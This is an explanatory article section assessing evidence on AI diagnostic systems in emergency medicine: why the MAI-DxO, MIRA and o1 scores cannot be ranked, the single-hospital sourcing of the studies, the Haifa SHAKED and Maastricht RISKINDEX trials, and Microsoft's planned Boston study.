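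### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

MIRA scored 87.8%, MAI-DxO 80.3% and o1 67.1%. The three tests differed in almost everything that affects a score, so these results don't show how the systems rank at diagnosis.

| Test | Cases | Information supplied | What counted as correct | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, emergency set | 325 admitted patients | Short summary, the rest on request | A single diagnosis, marked 4 or 5 out of 5 | 46.8% | 80.3% |
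| Brodeur and colleagues, triage | 76 admitted patients | Nurse's triage record | Exact or very close diagnosis in a list of up to five | 50.0% and 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, admission (preprint) | 79 admitted patients | Doctors' notes and assessments | Exact or very close diagnosis in a list of up to five | 68.4% and 75.9% | 79.7% |
| Ferber and colleagues | 311 patients with one of eight diseases | Interview with a simulated patient, tests on request | The recorded diagnosis | 71.1% and 78.1% | 87.8% |

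The number of answers allowed can greatly change a score. In another part of their study, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, 143 difficult cases from the NEJM. Its list included the right diagnosis in 78% of them, but ranked it first in only 52%. SDBench accepts a single diagnosis, so its participants get no credit for a correct second guess. o1's 67.1% on the emergency cases would almost certainly have been lower if only the first diagnosis on each list had counted.

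Scores also depend on the mix of diseases. Based on its own results, MIRA would have scored about 72% on a set of only pneumonia cases and about 99% on a set of only appendicitis cases. MAI-DxO's score falls between the two, so nobody can tell whether MIRA would have done better or worse on the 325 patients without knowing how many had each disease.

The doctors' scores also suggest that the tests differed. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, a separate comparison on emergency cases, expert doctors diagnosed 92% correctly and several versions of ChatGPT between 97% and 99%. Differences in skill might explain part of the range in doctors' scores from 47% to 92%, but probably not most of it. The lead over doctors is also hard to compare, because no system can lead by more than 8 points where doctors score 92%.

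Having to get information through a typed interface was probably not the main reason Microsoft's doctors did so poorly. Doctors in the MIRA study also had to question a simulated patient and order tests, yet they scored 71% and 78%, similar to the 68% and 76% that Brodeur's doctors reached at admission with the full notes. More likely reasons are a wider range of diseases, a stricter standard for the final answer, or less experience with hospital patients.

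The best way to rank the systems would be to run them on the same cases. MIRA's cases and Microsoft's emergency set both come from databases that approved researchers can use, so a team with access could test both systems on Microsoft's 325 cases, with the same simulated patient and the same grader. It could also test a current language model without any added software, to see whether either system improves on it.

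### How much of the evidence comes from one hospital

Microsoft, Brodeur, Ferber and Hager drew all their patients from Beth Israel Deaconess. Microsoft, Ferber and Hager also took their cases from linked databases, so some of the same people may appear in more than one study. A man treated there for appendicitis in 2015 could be among Hager's 2,400 cases, MIRA's 574 and Microsoft's 325.

The studies still partly confirm one another. Different teams used different models, software, comparison doctors and marking methods. A programming error or a lenient marker in one study would not explain why recent models outscored doctors in all of them. The teams were not completely separate, though, because Eric Horvitz, one of Brodeur's co-authors, works at Microsoft.

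Agreement between these studies can't show that the results would hold at other hospitals. Notes at a large teaching hospital are long, partly because senior doctors add their own to those of trainees. Brodeur and colleagues included both sets of notes where they existed. A small hospital may have only one doctor at night, who may write just a few lines. If language models depend on detailed notes more than doctors do, their lead over doctors would be smaller there. But it could also be larger, because o1 had its biggest lead at triage, when the least information was available.

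Patients differ between hospitals as well. An emergency department in a farming area sees more pesticide poisoning, and one in a tropical country has to consider malaria in almost anyone with a fever. A model that learned about these diseases from textbooks may still misjudge how likely they are at a particular hospital.

### An AI tool that doctors gradually stopped opening

Studies of past records can't show what happens when a doctor with a full waiting room has an AI tool available. That requires a prospective study, which follows patients from enrollment.

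SHAKED, a system built on several language models, has had such a test. It runs at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel, where it analyzes each emergency patient's data and suggests possible diagnoses and treatments. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The four-week study covered 1,138 patients in two emergency units working side by side. Doctors in one unit had access to SHAKED, and those in the other worked as usual.

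Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be clinically appropriate, though an appropriate suggestion is not necessarily a correct diagnosis. With a sample of 100, the true share of inappropriate outputs could plausibly be as high as 5%. The researchers also found no harm to patients, but if about half of the patients were in the unit with SHAKED, a harm that affected one patient in 1,000 might easily not have occurred during the four weeks.

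The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with specialists took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. An entry on the trial registration site Syfrah appears to describe this study and lists length of stay as the main outcome. If it is the same study, SHAKED made no difference to the main outcome.

This conflicts with the developers' claim, reported in July by Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), that SHAKED had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. Both accounts could be accurate, since the developers may have measured a different period or only the patients who were admitted. But comparing a department before and after it adopts a tool can make other changes, such as extra staff or a quieter season, look like the tool's effect. The study is better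 evidence because it compared two units working at the same time, which avoids much of this problem.

One likely reason for the lack of effect is that doctors used SHAKED less over time. Their use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% for every additional hour at work.

Suppose a doctor opens the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the odds drop by 28% each hour, after four hours they are 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or about 0.4 to 1, so the doctor opens the tool for about 29% of patients. After eight hours, the figure is about 10%.

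Yesil attributes the decline to tiredness and to software that added work when the department was busy. That is plausible, but the hour of the shift doesn't directly measure tiredness. Late in a shift, doctors may see fewer new patients and spend more time finishing cases they have already thought through. The decline over four weeks could also have happened because some doctors tried SHAKED out of curiosity and stopped once they had learned what it could do.

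The odds that doctors would use SHAKED were about three times as high when they were consulting radiologists. Yesil takes this as a sign that they saved it for complex decisions. Using it selectively might be sensible, because a doctor gains little from a second opinion on a simple case such as a broken wrist. But selective use makes a benefit hard to detect in the average length of stay. If a tool saved 30 minutes in one case out of ten and none in the others, the average stay would fall by only three minutes.

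MAI-DxO might face less of this problem if it interviewed patients while they waited, since the doctor would have nothing to type. The doctor would still have to read its conclusions and decide whether to trust them, and even a correct diagnosis would have no effect on the patient if nobody read it.

### Better predictions, same treatment

In the MARS-ED trial at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands, doctors saw the software's output, but it almost never changed what they did. The software, RISKINDEX, is a machine-learning score rather than a language model. It uses a patient's age, sex and routine blood results to predict the risk of death within 31 days.

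ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reported that researchers randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients to usual care with the score (644 patients) or without it (659). Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a clear difference in their outcomes would probably be due to the score.

RISKINDEX predicted deaths better than the doctors did. The trial measured this by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. RISKINDEX scored 0.84. Doctors were asked how worried they were, how ill the patient seemed, and whether the patient's death would surprise them, and their answers scored between 0.73 and 0.76.

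But access to the score changed the treatment plan of only one patient in 644. The two groups had similar rates of admission to the hospital and to intensive care, and similar lengths of stay. Forty-five patients died in each group.

The score was higher or lower than doctors had expected in about half of cases, so it wasn't only confirming what they already believed. The timing may have limited its effect more, since doctors saw the score only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, and acting on it meant reconsidering that plan. The score also doesn't show what to do differently. If an 80-year-old with pneumonia is already in hospital on antibiotics, learning that her risk of death is 20% instead of 10% doesn't point to another treatment.

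A diagnosis is more useful in this respect. If MAI-DxO suggested a burst artery to a doctor who suspected a kidney stone, the doctor would know which scan to order. The Dutch result is therefore weak evidence about what MAI-DxO would do in practice, though it does show that software can beat doctors at a prediction without improving their decisions.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect on survival. Researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group, more than seven times as many as in Maastricht, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 7% to 5.6%. The tool changed only one plan in 644, so it could hardly have prevented that many deaths. But a trial of a diagnostic system that doctors did act on would need to be about this large to detect such a fall.

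### Microsoft's planned study in Boston

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO in a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments, EconoTimes reported. Microsoft did not give a start date, and by early December 2026 there were no reports that the study had begun.

Testing with real patients would avoid several of the simulation's weaknesses, because patients describe symptoms in their own words and no Gatekeeper would fill the gaps with details that fit the diagnosis.

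The study could also include people who turn out to have nothing serious, who are missing from the 325 cases. This depends on whom the researchers enroll, but Microsoft's interest in waiting-room triage suggests that many participants would go home the same day. Even 200 such patients would help distinguish a system that wrongly suspects serious disease in 4% of them (8 false alarms) from one that does so in 32% (64 false alarms).

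Missed emergencies would be much harder to study because they are rare. If one in 200 patients sent home had a dangerous illness that doctors had overlooked, a study of 1,000 patients sent home would include only about five such cases. MAI-DxO might catch all five or none of them by chance.

The researchers will also need a way to decide which was right when MAI-DxO and a doctor disagree. If they treat the doctor's evaluation as correct, MAI-DxO can match the doctors but never beat them. The method Brodeur and colleagues used at the same hospital would work better. Independent doctors could read each patient's record some weeks later, including any return visits, and decide on a final diagnosis without knowing which suggestions came from MAI-DxO and which from a doctor.

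The available accounts do not report whether MAI-DxO will be able to choose tests. If it only interviews patients, the study will cover just the questioning part of what SDBench measured. MAI-DxO would then probably score below 80%, because many diagnoses depend on a scan or a blood test. A fair comparison would be with a doctor who had also only talked to the patient.

It is also unclear whether the treating doctors will see MAI-DxO's conclusions. Hiding them is safer for a first study and keeps the doctors' evaluations independent. But a study that hides them can't show whether the system helps anyone. To find that out, researchers would have to give its advice to some doctors and not to others, as in Maastricht, and record how often the doctors who receive it read it, as in Haifa.

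The planned study will take place at the hospital whose records supplied the 325 emergency cases. If MAI-DxO does much worse with real patients than it did in the simulation, a change of hospital can't be the reason. The researchers could then look for the cause in the switch from records to people, although the hospital's patients and practices may also have changed since 2019, when the records end.

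The disadvantage of testing MAI-DxO in Boston is that it may do better there than it would elsewhere. Microsoft's developers had that hospital's records while they worked on the 2026 version, and they set some of the cases aside for training and validation. Even if they never deliberately tuned the system to the hospital, they may have kept changes that happened to suit its patients. A good result in Boston would justify a larger trial, but Microsoft would need to run part of that trial at hospitals that had no role in building the test, including some smaller ones with fewer specialists.
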